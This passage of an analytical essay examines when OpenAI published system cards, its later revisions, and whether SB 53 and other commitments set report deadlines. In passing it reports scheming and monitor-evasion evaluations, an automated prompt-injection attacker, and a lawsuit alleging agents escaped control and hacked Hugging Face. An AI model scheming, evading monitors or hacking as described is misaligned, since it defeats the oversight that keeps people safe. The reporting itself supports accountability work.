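OpenAI also promised to explain how it had "improved safety prior to launch", which is ambiguous because the product had two launches. It may have meant its work before February 2, since it had used "launching" for the Pro release earlier in the introduction. But it published the card on the day of the wider release and had just mentioned the testing in between, so it may have meant all its work before February 25. Its statement that it did a final round of tests for severe risks "before model launch" is ambiguous in the same way, though it must have finished at least some of those tests by February 3, when it announced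 the Medium rating.

OpenAI asked red teamers to get risky advice, such as help planning an attack, from several models with web access, and to rank the answers by safety. It then turned the conversations into an automated test. The two methods ranked o3-mini and deep research differently. The red teamers judged o3-mini safer than deep research about 55% of the time, but in the automated test o3-mini avoided unsafe answers 61% of the time, compared with 67% for deep research. Deep research did better than GPT-4o on both.

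If OpenAI did this work after February 2, the delay gave readers some useful detail about one kind of misuse. OpenAI could have added that detail to an existing card in a page or two.

OpenAI's discovery that deep research had looked up answers in the hacking tests would be a better argument for waiting. In a rushed card, OpenAI might have presented the 70% score as a measure of hacking skill. But the discovery is undated too, and OpenAI may have made it before launch.

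Elsewhere, the extra time didn't lead to a correction. OpenAI knew that the 13% figure for invented facts was too high but left the fix to future versions of the test. It also warned that scores for the model "used in production" might differ from those in the card because of final settings and instructions. That may be standard wording, but customers had been using the product for three weeks by then, so OpenAI could have rerun some tests on the version they were using.

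### The outside evaluations of GPT-4o

The GPT-4o card is better evidence for waiting because it includes evaluations done after the release. OpenAI wrote that it worked with two independent organizations, METR and Apollo Research, after releasing the text version. Zach Stein-Perlman described their evaluations as "post-deployment" when he shared the card on LessWrong. OpenAI couldn't have included these evaluations in a card published on May 13.

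METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do without human help, tested GPT-4o on 86 long tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity, research and general computer use. It connected the model to a simple program that let it work on a virtual computer, and compared it with people working under different time limits. METR found no significant increase over GPT-4 in what the model could do without human help.

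Apollo Research tested GPT-4o for the abilities a model would need for scheming, which Apollo defines as gaming human oversight to achieve a goal. GPT-4o was good at answering questions about what other people believe and moderately good at answering questions about itself, but it did poorly when it had to apply this reasoning while carrying out a task. Apollo concluded that GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming.

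These findings supported OpenAI's own rating of GPT-4o as Low for autonomy, which it gave after the model failed all 100 attempts at tasks related to copying itself and acquiring resources. Independent confirmation is still valuable when a company evaluates its own product, and Apollo examined a danger that OpenAI's four risk categories barely covered.

Some tests also take time no matter how many people work on them. OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people to find out whether GPT-4o's voice could change their political preferences. When it surveyed them again a week later, the effect had almost disappeared. OpenAI couldn't have gotten the second result in less than a week, though it could have started a study like this well before a release.

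Outside evaluators can also work before launch if a company gives them access in time. METR published its GPT-4o findings on August 7, 2024, the day before OpenAI published its system card, according to *Evaluation reports*, METR's list of its work. METR published its reports on o1-preview, GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5 on the days those models launched. It had access to GPT-5 four weeks before release. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) called the GPT-5 evaluation "a big step forward". OpenAI had answered a checklist of questions about the model, which made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading.

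By September 2026, OpenAI could include evaluations from Apollo and Britain's AI Security Institute in the first version of the Astra card. The 23-day wait for the deep research card doesn't seem to have produced a METR evaluation, since METR's list has no entry for deep research.

### The o1 card and the model customers got

OpenAI released o1 in December 2024 and published its system card the same day. Some readers were puzzled because o1 scored worse on several tests than o1-preview, the early version it replaced. The analyst Dylan Patel concluded that OpenAI had made the model worse.

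An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon gave a different explanation, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in his critique of the card. Roon said OpenAI had run its tests for severe risks on an earlier version of o1 that was worse at following instructions, and that he wasn't sure why the company hadn't communicated this better. Mowshowitz had written a full draft of his review before he realized the tests were run on an earlier version. He asked OpenAI which results applied to the released model, and two days later had not received a substantive answer.

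This kind of mismatch arises easily when a company tests, trains and writes at the same time. Engineers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. The safety team picks one and spends days or weeks testing it, partly because it takes work to bring out everything a model can do, and then someone writes up the results. Meanwhile, other engineers keep training the model, so by launch day the company has a better checkpoint and a report on an older one. It can release the older model, postpone the launch to test the newer one, or release the newer one with the older results. OpenAI did the last of these for o1, at least for part of the card.

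The error also tended to understate risk, because a weaker checkpoint makes a model look less capable than it is and OpenAI's risk ratings depend on capability. Roon argued that the tests were meant to certify that a model isn't dangerous, not to show off its abilities. But a low score on a weaker version is poor evidence that the stronger one is safe.

Outside testers had the same difficulty. METR had also received an earlier checkpoint, although Mowshowitz assumed it had tested the finished model. METR found that o1 did about as well as people given two hours per task. It thought around 70% of o1's failures were probably spurious, for instance because the model misused its tools, and OpenAI hadn't told METR which tool formats it had trained the model on. The American and British government institutes also tested o1 before release, but their joint report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) describes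 what they tested as "a version of" the model.

Publishing later wouldn't by itself have fixed the o1 card. METR published a longer report on January 31, 2025, about eight weeks after the launch, but it gave more detail about the checkpoint METR had tested and no results for the one customers were using. To correct its own card, OpenAI would have had to repeat the tests. When someone asked Roon why the company didn't do that and revise the card, he answered that progress was so rapid that OpenAI had to write more cards. His answer suggests a shortage of staff time, which a delay would relieve only if the next model didn't arrive first.

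If new tests had shown that the finished o1 was more dangerous than the checkpoint, customers would already have had it. Postponing the launch would have let OpenAI test the finished model before customers had it. Labeling every result with the checkpoint it came from would have been a much easier improvement, and OpenAI could have done that on launch day.

The deep research card is clearer about which model version produced which scores. It distinguishes the "final launched" model from a research version without the extra safety training. The 23-day wait may have helped, but OpenAI could have labeled the scores this clearly without waiting that long.

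Testing and final changes still overlap. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the GPT-6.2 card, OpenAI saw that the two models had become easier to trick into giving harmful answers, so it changed when they refuse high-risk requests. OpenAI reported both the problem and the change in the launch-day card, and Mowshowitz praised the company for saying so plainly.

### Cards that OpenAI revised after launch

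A company can also publish a card on the first day and revise it as it learns more. OpenAI did this repeatedly in 2026:

| Card | First published | What OpenAI changed | Date of change | Days after first version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April 23 | Added safeguards for use through the API | April 24 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 | June 26 | Published a new edition for general release, with stricter cybersecurity safeguards | July 9 | 13 |
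| GPT-5.6 | June 26 | Added tests against an automated attacker | August 3 | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | Clarified and partly rewrote the sections on alignment | September 9 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | Corrected health scores, added newer alignment tests and two sibling models | September 22 | 19 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | Added an appendix on dots | September 29 | 26 |

The GPT-5.5 revision is the simplest example of OpenAI expanding a card as it expanded access to the model. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' documents, reproduces OpenAI's note that it had added information about safeguards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro in the API. OpenAI could tell other readers about the model before the API section was ready. It released GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API simultaneously, as Rojas reported, so there was no later API stage to wait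 for. OpenAI also included a change log at the top of that card's contents.

GPT-5.6 offers the best test of whether waiting improves a card, because OpenAI published one edition for the limited preview in June and another for general release in July. Many results are the same in both. In each edition, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 60.5 on a health benchmark for professional use, and OpenAI forecasts that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of its responses would violate the harassment policy. The scores for resisting hidden instructions and the risk ratings didn't change either.

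The July edition's main news was about safeguards. OpenAI said that Sol's protections against cyberattacks now blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of previous models. Because they would sometimes interfere with legitimate work, users could retry a blocked request on a less capable model. This information mattered to new customers, but it would not have justified keeping the other findings private for 13 days. If OpenAI had held back the card until general release, as it did with deep research, readers would have waited for many numbers the company already had in June.

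OpenAI added results from the automated attacker GPT-Red to the card 25 days after general release. OpenAI trained this model to invent new attacks, and it is particularly good at prompt injection. OpenAI dated the new passage, so readers can see that the results came later. The deep research card doesn't date any passages this way, even though its introduction mentions a second round of testing.

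### What a change log can and can't fix

The Astra card shows how much can need correcting after publication. OpenAI took 19 days to correct the scores from its misconfigured health tests. Six days after launch, it had clarified which alignment tests it built after training the model. When a test was built affects how much a good score means, because a model may do well in situations that resemble its training and still behave badly elsewhere. OpenAI also added a warning that finding no failures in its tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

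Around the same time, Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI's card contained claims about Astra's alignment that seemed unjustified to him. OpenAI didn't mention any critics in its log, so it's unclear whether complaints like his prompted any of the changes.

Waiting until September 22 to publish the card would have made its health scores right from the start only if OpenAI had found the error just as quickly without publishing. Waiting would also have delayed the card's disclosure of Astra's Critical rating and the evidence for it by 19 days to fix a few health scores.

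Revisions do have drawbacks for readers. The first version of a card gets most of the attention. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026), published the day after Astra's launch, had a headline about the model being "better at hiding". People who read the first reports probably wouldn't check for corrections weeks later. Revisions can also remove information. On September 9, OpenAI deleted a chart about metagaming, which is when a model reasons about how its work will be graded or monitored instead of only doing the task. OpenAI said the chart was confusing and replaced it with examples, but readers need the original version to judge whether the chart was confusing.

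The updates are also spread over many documents. OpenAI described GPT-6 Sol in an appendix to the Astra card on September 22, then covered a new version in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on October 7. *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.1 Terra, and *GPT-5.6 August Updates* is separate from the GPT-5.6 card. Publishing a new document keeps the old results intact, which helps anyone studying a model's history but is less convenient for a customer who wants to know how the current version behaves.

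A company could also publish a thin first version and delay the rest. After GPT-5's launch, OpenAI took 81 days to publish the better tests for emotional distress mentioned in the card. Readers at least knew what was missing, which they couldn't have known if the whole card had been late.

Revising a system card after publication therefore removes most of the conflict between speed and accuracy, provided the company dates its changes, keeps old versions available and identifies the model it tested. Revisions can't correct a release decision that was based on the wrong results. They also take work, and Roon's answer about o1 suggests that OpenAI was already struggling to keep up with the writing in 2024.

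OpenAI could have published deep research's four risk ratings and the finished tests on February 2, named the risks it was still examining, and added those results on February 25.

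## Whether a release to one paid tier counts as public, under OpenAI's promises and under the law

In February 2025, a month of ChatGPT Pro cost $200 and included 100 deep research queries. OpenAI didn't vet buyers, so anyone in an eligible country who could pay could use deep research.

Whether this was a public release matters because OpenAI had promised the White House that it would publish reports on its significant public releases. California has since passed a law that requires a report whenever a developer deploys a new frontier model, whoever the customers are.

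### What a price and a quota can limit

A price and a quota reduce how much people use a product, but they do little to limit the most harmful thing one customer could do with it. Some invented round numbers show the difference. Suppose that 100,000 people had Pro and 10 million had Plus, that everyone used their full allowance, and that one answer in 10,000 contained a harmful mistake:

| | Pro only, from February 2 | Pro and Plus, from February 25 |
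|---|---|---|
| People with access | 100,000 | 10.1 million |
| Total queries a month | 10 million | 112 million |
| Harmful mistakes a month | 1,000 | 11,200 |
| Most queries from one account | 100 | 120 |
| Cost of 100 queries | $200 | $200 |

On these numbers, restricting the product to Pro prevents about 90% of the harmful mistakes. But a single account could run almost as many queries before February 25 as after it, and the price of 100 queries did not change. Plus subscribers paid a tenth of the Pro price for a tenth of the queries, so someone who wanted 100 still had to buy Pro or open ten Plus accounts.

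The price may also keep out some malicious people. If one subscriber in a million were planning something terrible, there would be about ten such people across both tiers, but only a one-in-ten chance of there being one among the Pro subscribers. This large reduction is probably the best argument for treating a Pro launch as a minor event, but it assumes that would-be attackers are spread evenly among subscribers. Someone already planning an attack has a strong reason to pay if they think the product would help. If half of these would-be attackers would pay $200, the price would only halve the number with access.

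In February 2025, the limited abilities of the model, which OpenAI had rated Medium, probably did more to prevent a catastrophe than the $200 price did. Relying on the same price to restrict access to a much more capable model would be far less reassuring.

OpenAI can also limit a release to individually chosen users, as it did for the GPT-5.6 preview in June 2026. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reported that the US government selected the users, while OpenAI described a smaller role for the government. Either way, whoever chose the users could reject a suspicious applicant, however much the applicant offered to pay.

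Approved partners can ask OpenAI privately for its test results, but Pro subscribers can read only what the company publishes. Pro subscribers therefore needed a public system card more than the GPT-5.6 partners did. Yet OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 card on the first day of the preview, and published the deep research card 23 days after Pro subscribers got access.

### Three promises, none with a deadline

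No law required OpenAI to publish a safety report when deep research launched, as Steven Adler told TechCrunch (2025) that April. But TechCrunch noted that OpenAI had made several transparency commitments to governments. In 2023, the company had called system cards "a key part" of its approach to accountability.

OpenAI had made two relevant promises by February 2025, and it added another in April:

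| Promise | Releases covered | Deadline for the report |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | "All new significant model public releases" of models beyond the industry frontier | None |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Frontier models and systems, however widely released | None |
| Preparedness Framework, version 2, April 2025 | "Major deployments" | None |

In the sixth of the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies promised reports covering their safety evaluations, significant limitations, effects such as bias, and adversarial testing results. The commitments do not define "public release". In ordinary English, a product that anyone can buy is on sale to the public, even if it is expensive.

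The rest of the document mostly supports that reading. It lists GPT-4 among "currently released models", and in July 2023 ChatGPT users needed a paid subscription to choose GPT-4, although Microsoft's Bing chatbot offered a version for free. The companies also acknowledged that "users should understand the known capabilities and limitations" of the systems they use, and Pro subscribers are users from their first query.

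OpenAI could answer that the words "significant" and "public" must exclude some releases, and that a launch to a small fraction of its customers is a natural one to exclude. This is a defensible reading of a vague phrase, but it would be more convincing if OpenAI had published that reading before relying on it.

The White House commitments apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Deep research probably qualified, since it scored almost three times as high as o1 on Humanity's Last Exam, though someone could argue that a slow research tool isn't more powerful overall. OpenAI didn't make that argument, and accepted that deep research should have a card. It disagreed with its critics only about when to publish it.

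The sixth commitment sets no deadline, but the preamble comes close to setting one. In it, the White House describes a duty to check that products are safe "before introducing them to the public", by testing them and "making the results of those assessments public". Together, these phrases suggest that companies should publish the results before they release the product. But the phrases appear in a statement of principles, and the companies didn't repeat the point in the numbered promise. Zvi Mowshowitz's complaint that OpenAI had gone against the spirit of the pledges therefore seems about right, though OpenAI didn't clearly break their wording.

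The companies intended these commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. No such regulations were in force in February 2025, and OpenAI published a progress report on its voluntary commitments the same week it launched deep research. The California law may have ended the reporting promise in January 2026, at least for the most severe risks. The law doesn't cover bias or fairness, so the promise to report on those may still apply.

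OpenAI and 15 other organizations made a broader promise in Seoul. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which AGORA reproduces in its online archive of AI policy documents, commits them to assess a frontier system's risks before deploying it and to provide "public transparency" about how they did so. They may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, if the harm from publishing would be out of proportion to the benefit. The document defines frontier AI by its abilities, so a system can qualify whether a company sells it to one tier or gives it to everyone.

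The signatories promised to publish their overall safety frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025, but they set no deadline for reports on individual models. OpenAI therefore didn't miss a Seoul deadline with deep research.

OpenAI did less well on another part of the Seoul text. The signatories accepted that their approaches might change, and promised to explain any changes publicly and give their reasons. If OpenAI's distinction between Pro and Plus was a new approach, the company owed the public an explanation. Its February 3 note gave the timing of the card but no reason for it.

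The April 2025 promise came too late to apply to the launch of deep research. OpenAI advertised clearer guidance on how it would "evaluate, govern, and disclose" in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). But the guidance did not define "major deployments", so OpenAI could have argued either way about whether a product like deep research was one.

### California's deadline

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 1, 2026. It requires a developer that deploys a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" the deployment (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

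Deploying a model means making it "available to a third party for use", modification, copying or combination with other software. The only exception is access whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

The definition has no minimum number of users and no exemption for expensive products. It also doesn't contain the word "public", so the argument over the White House commitments doesn't arise. A Pro subscriber is a third party, and so is a partner whom OpenAI has approved.

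SB 53 sets launch day as the deadline for the report. The National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) describes the report as due "at or before" deployment, which is closer to the law's text than the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, which is slightly too strict in describing it as due before deployment. A developer can publish the report and release the product at the same time, so the law doesn't give outsiders time to read the report before customers get access.

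### Applying the law to deep research

OpenAI couldn't have broken SB 53 in February 2025, because Governor Gavin Newsom didn't sign it until that September. A launch like deep research's would probably count as a deployment today, since Pro subscribers pay for the product and use it for their own work. OpenAI also learns from their use, which is the idea behind iterative deployment, but it would have to show that it gave them access primarily to evaluate the model, which would be hard to argue about a product it was selling for $200 a month.

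The exception fits red teamers and outside evaluators such as METR much better. A/B tests, such as those OpenAI ran on ordinary ChatGPT users before it launched GPT-5, are harder to classify because OpenAI wanted to evaluate the model while the users wanted answers. The legislature didn't specify whose purpose counts, so a company might be able to run such tests without publishing a report.

It is less clear whether the model would count as a frontier model. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. If each chip did 400 trillion useful operations a second, 30,000 chips would need a little over three months to perform that many.

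A developer has to add up the computing power used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. This matters for reasoning models, which companies make by giving an existing model more training. The total for deep research would include training the underlying model, turning it into an early version of o3, and training that version on browsing tasks. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published that total, so outsiders can't tell whether the product would have crossed the threshold.

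OpenAI justified releasing GPT-4.1 without a safety report by saying it wasn't a frontier model. Under SB 53, whether a model counts as frontier depends on how much computing was used to train it, not on how the developer describes it, and only the developer knows that figure. California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the law's definitions each year, starting by January 1, 2027. In doing so, it must consider, among other factors, whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered.

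A model also has to be new or "substantially modified". Customers had never used the early o3 before deep research, so it would probably have counted as new.

Updates to existing models are harder to classify. Under SB 53, large developers must describe in their safety frameworks how they decide when a model has been "substantially modified" enough to need a new report. OpenAI didn't define that term in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet this law and European rules. In the nearest passage, which concerns models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI wrote that it might update a report if further training materially changed a model's capabilities, or if new uses or integrations materially increased its risk.

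By that standard, OpenAI would have had good reason to publish a new report on deep research even if o3 had already been on sale, because the product combined the model with a browser and Python. The case for a new report on the October 2025 update to GPT-5 Instant is weaker, because OpenAI trained the model to respond better to people in distress, which probably didn't make a catastrophe more likely. SB 53 might therefore allow a repeat of that update's 24-day lag.

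### A short report would be enough

If the law had applied to deep research, OpenAI would have needed only a short document on February 2. Every frontier developer has to provide some basic facts:

- its website and a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages the model supports and the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on them

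A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and any other steps it took under its safety framework. It can publish all of this in a system card, but a system card isn't required. It can remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years.

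OpenAI had published much of this by February 3, 2025, in its launch post and the note it added the next day. The biggest omission was any mention of outside evaluators. The single word "Medium" is also debatable as a summary of results. OpenAI could probably have met the requirement without finishing the card by publishing perhaps one more page, a day earlier.

Even so, that report might not have told customers much about everyday risks. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also play a specific role, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

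OpenAI would have had to summarize its biology tests on launch day, and probably its hacking tests too. It could still have waited until February 25 to publish its results on personal data, invented facts and hidden instructions on web pages, and someone uploading a private file in the first week would then have been no better informed about those risks.

OpenAI might also have left out its warning that its models were close to helping novices create biological threats. The law bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A short report rating deep research Medium for biology would have been consistent with OpenAI's own assessment, and the warning was about where its models were heading.

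The California attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. That is what 5,000 Pro subscribers pay in a month, so the fine alone may not deter a company of OpenAI's size. The embarrassment of being found to have broken the law may matter more.

### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally had no equivalent of the public transparency report that California requires under SB 53, so it set no deadline for one. The Future of Privacy Forum compared the two in 2025, when the New York bill was waiting for Governor Kathy Hochul's decision. That version was stricter than SB 53 in other ways. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and could have paid up to $10 million for a first violation. They also couldn't have deployed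 a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments to bring it closer to California's law. The earlier version is therefore a poor guide to when a developer will have to publish a report in New York.

Under the EU's AI Act, a company makes a model available when it supplies the model commercially, whether or not customers pay. Companies can use the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the act. Those that sign the code agree to prepare a safety and security report before placing one of the most capable models on the European market, and to send the report to the European Commission's AI Office.

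The EU code is similar to SB 53 on timing, but under it companies report mainly to a regulator, the AI Office. A company could therefore report on time while the public still had no system card. These duties began in August 2025, six months after OpenAI opened deep research to Pro users in Europe.

OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28, 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. In it, the company treats the European report and the California transparency report as the same document and says it also publishes details of its assessments when a model launches.

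OpenAI didn't define a launch. If it still regarded a Pro-only release as less than a launch, it could read that sentence as allowing a delay. That reading wouldn't change the legal deadline for any model covered by SB 53, because the deadline depends on when a third party first gets the model for use.

Under the framework, OpenAI will also decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models covered by the European rules. It won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if the company plans to release a more capable model within a month. OpenAI releases models so often that it could use the last exception frequently.

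### The missing risk tiers

The main public accusation against OpenAI under SB 53 is about what its system cards contain. In September 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The allegations covered the GPT-5.6 preview, the full GPT-5.6 release and GPT-6 Astra, all of which had system cards on the day of release.

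The complaint is based on OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes risk tiers from 1 to 3 and four categories of risk: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Forlini reported that OpenAI hadn't assigned a tier in any category in its major releases since publishing the framework. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that companies can choose their own rules under SB 53 but must then follow them.

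OpenAI answered that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said it publishes its findings in system cards and safety frameworks, and that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. It had rated the models under that framework.

OpenAI's wording somewhat weakens the accusation. The company wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it didn't explicitly promise to publish the tiers in system cards. The accusation is weakest for harmful manipulation, because OpenAI never set out tiers for that category and said it might handle it better by monitoring products after release.

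The case is stronger for loss of control, the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI wrote that it currently estimates how severe and likely this risk is, and that it reviews the tiers in each category when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. If OpenAI assigned Astra a tier, SB 53 seems to require a public summary of that result. If it didn't, it may not have followed its own procedure. OpenAI's best defense is probably that it called most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory.

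The missing tier matters less for cybersecurity than for loss of control. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, and readers can compare that rating with Tier 3 in the newer document. Tier 3 describes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Readers can't make a similar comparison for loss of control because, as The Midas Project pointed out, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for it.

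The first edition of OpenAI's Astra card has about 50 pages on alignment and on how well people can monitor the model, including 12 on whether it can evade a monitor. These tests bear directly on the model's tier for loss of control, because OpenAI's description of Tier 2 includes the ability to reliably evade detection. But OpenAI left readers to work out the tier for themselves.

The Midas Project had made a similar accusation in February 2026 about GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that its policy required the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods. Both disputes were about what OpenAI had promised in its own policy. A developer has less room to argue about a report's deadline, because the law sets it. The main exception is the phrase "substantially modified", which developers interpret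 for themselves.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have changed its approach since the September complaint. Its GPT-6.2 card, published on November 17, still organizes its main capability ratings by the three Preparedness Framework categories, with separate sections for the tests behind each.

California did sue OpenAI the day before that card came out, but over how it tests models. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns the July attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. Its title page cites California's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, but not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. It also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

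The state also accuses OpenAI of withholding information from investigators. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes its complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. Publishing a system card on time wouldn't have resolved this dispute, which is about what a company owes investigators.

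SB 53 didn't cover the July attack, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the attack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

The state could still bring a case over the missing risk tiers. But no court appears to have ruled yet on what a transparency report must contain, or on whether a release to one paid tier triggers the deadline for publishing one.
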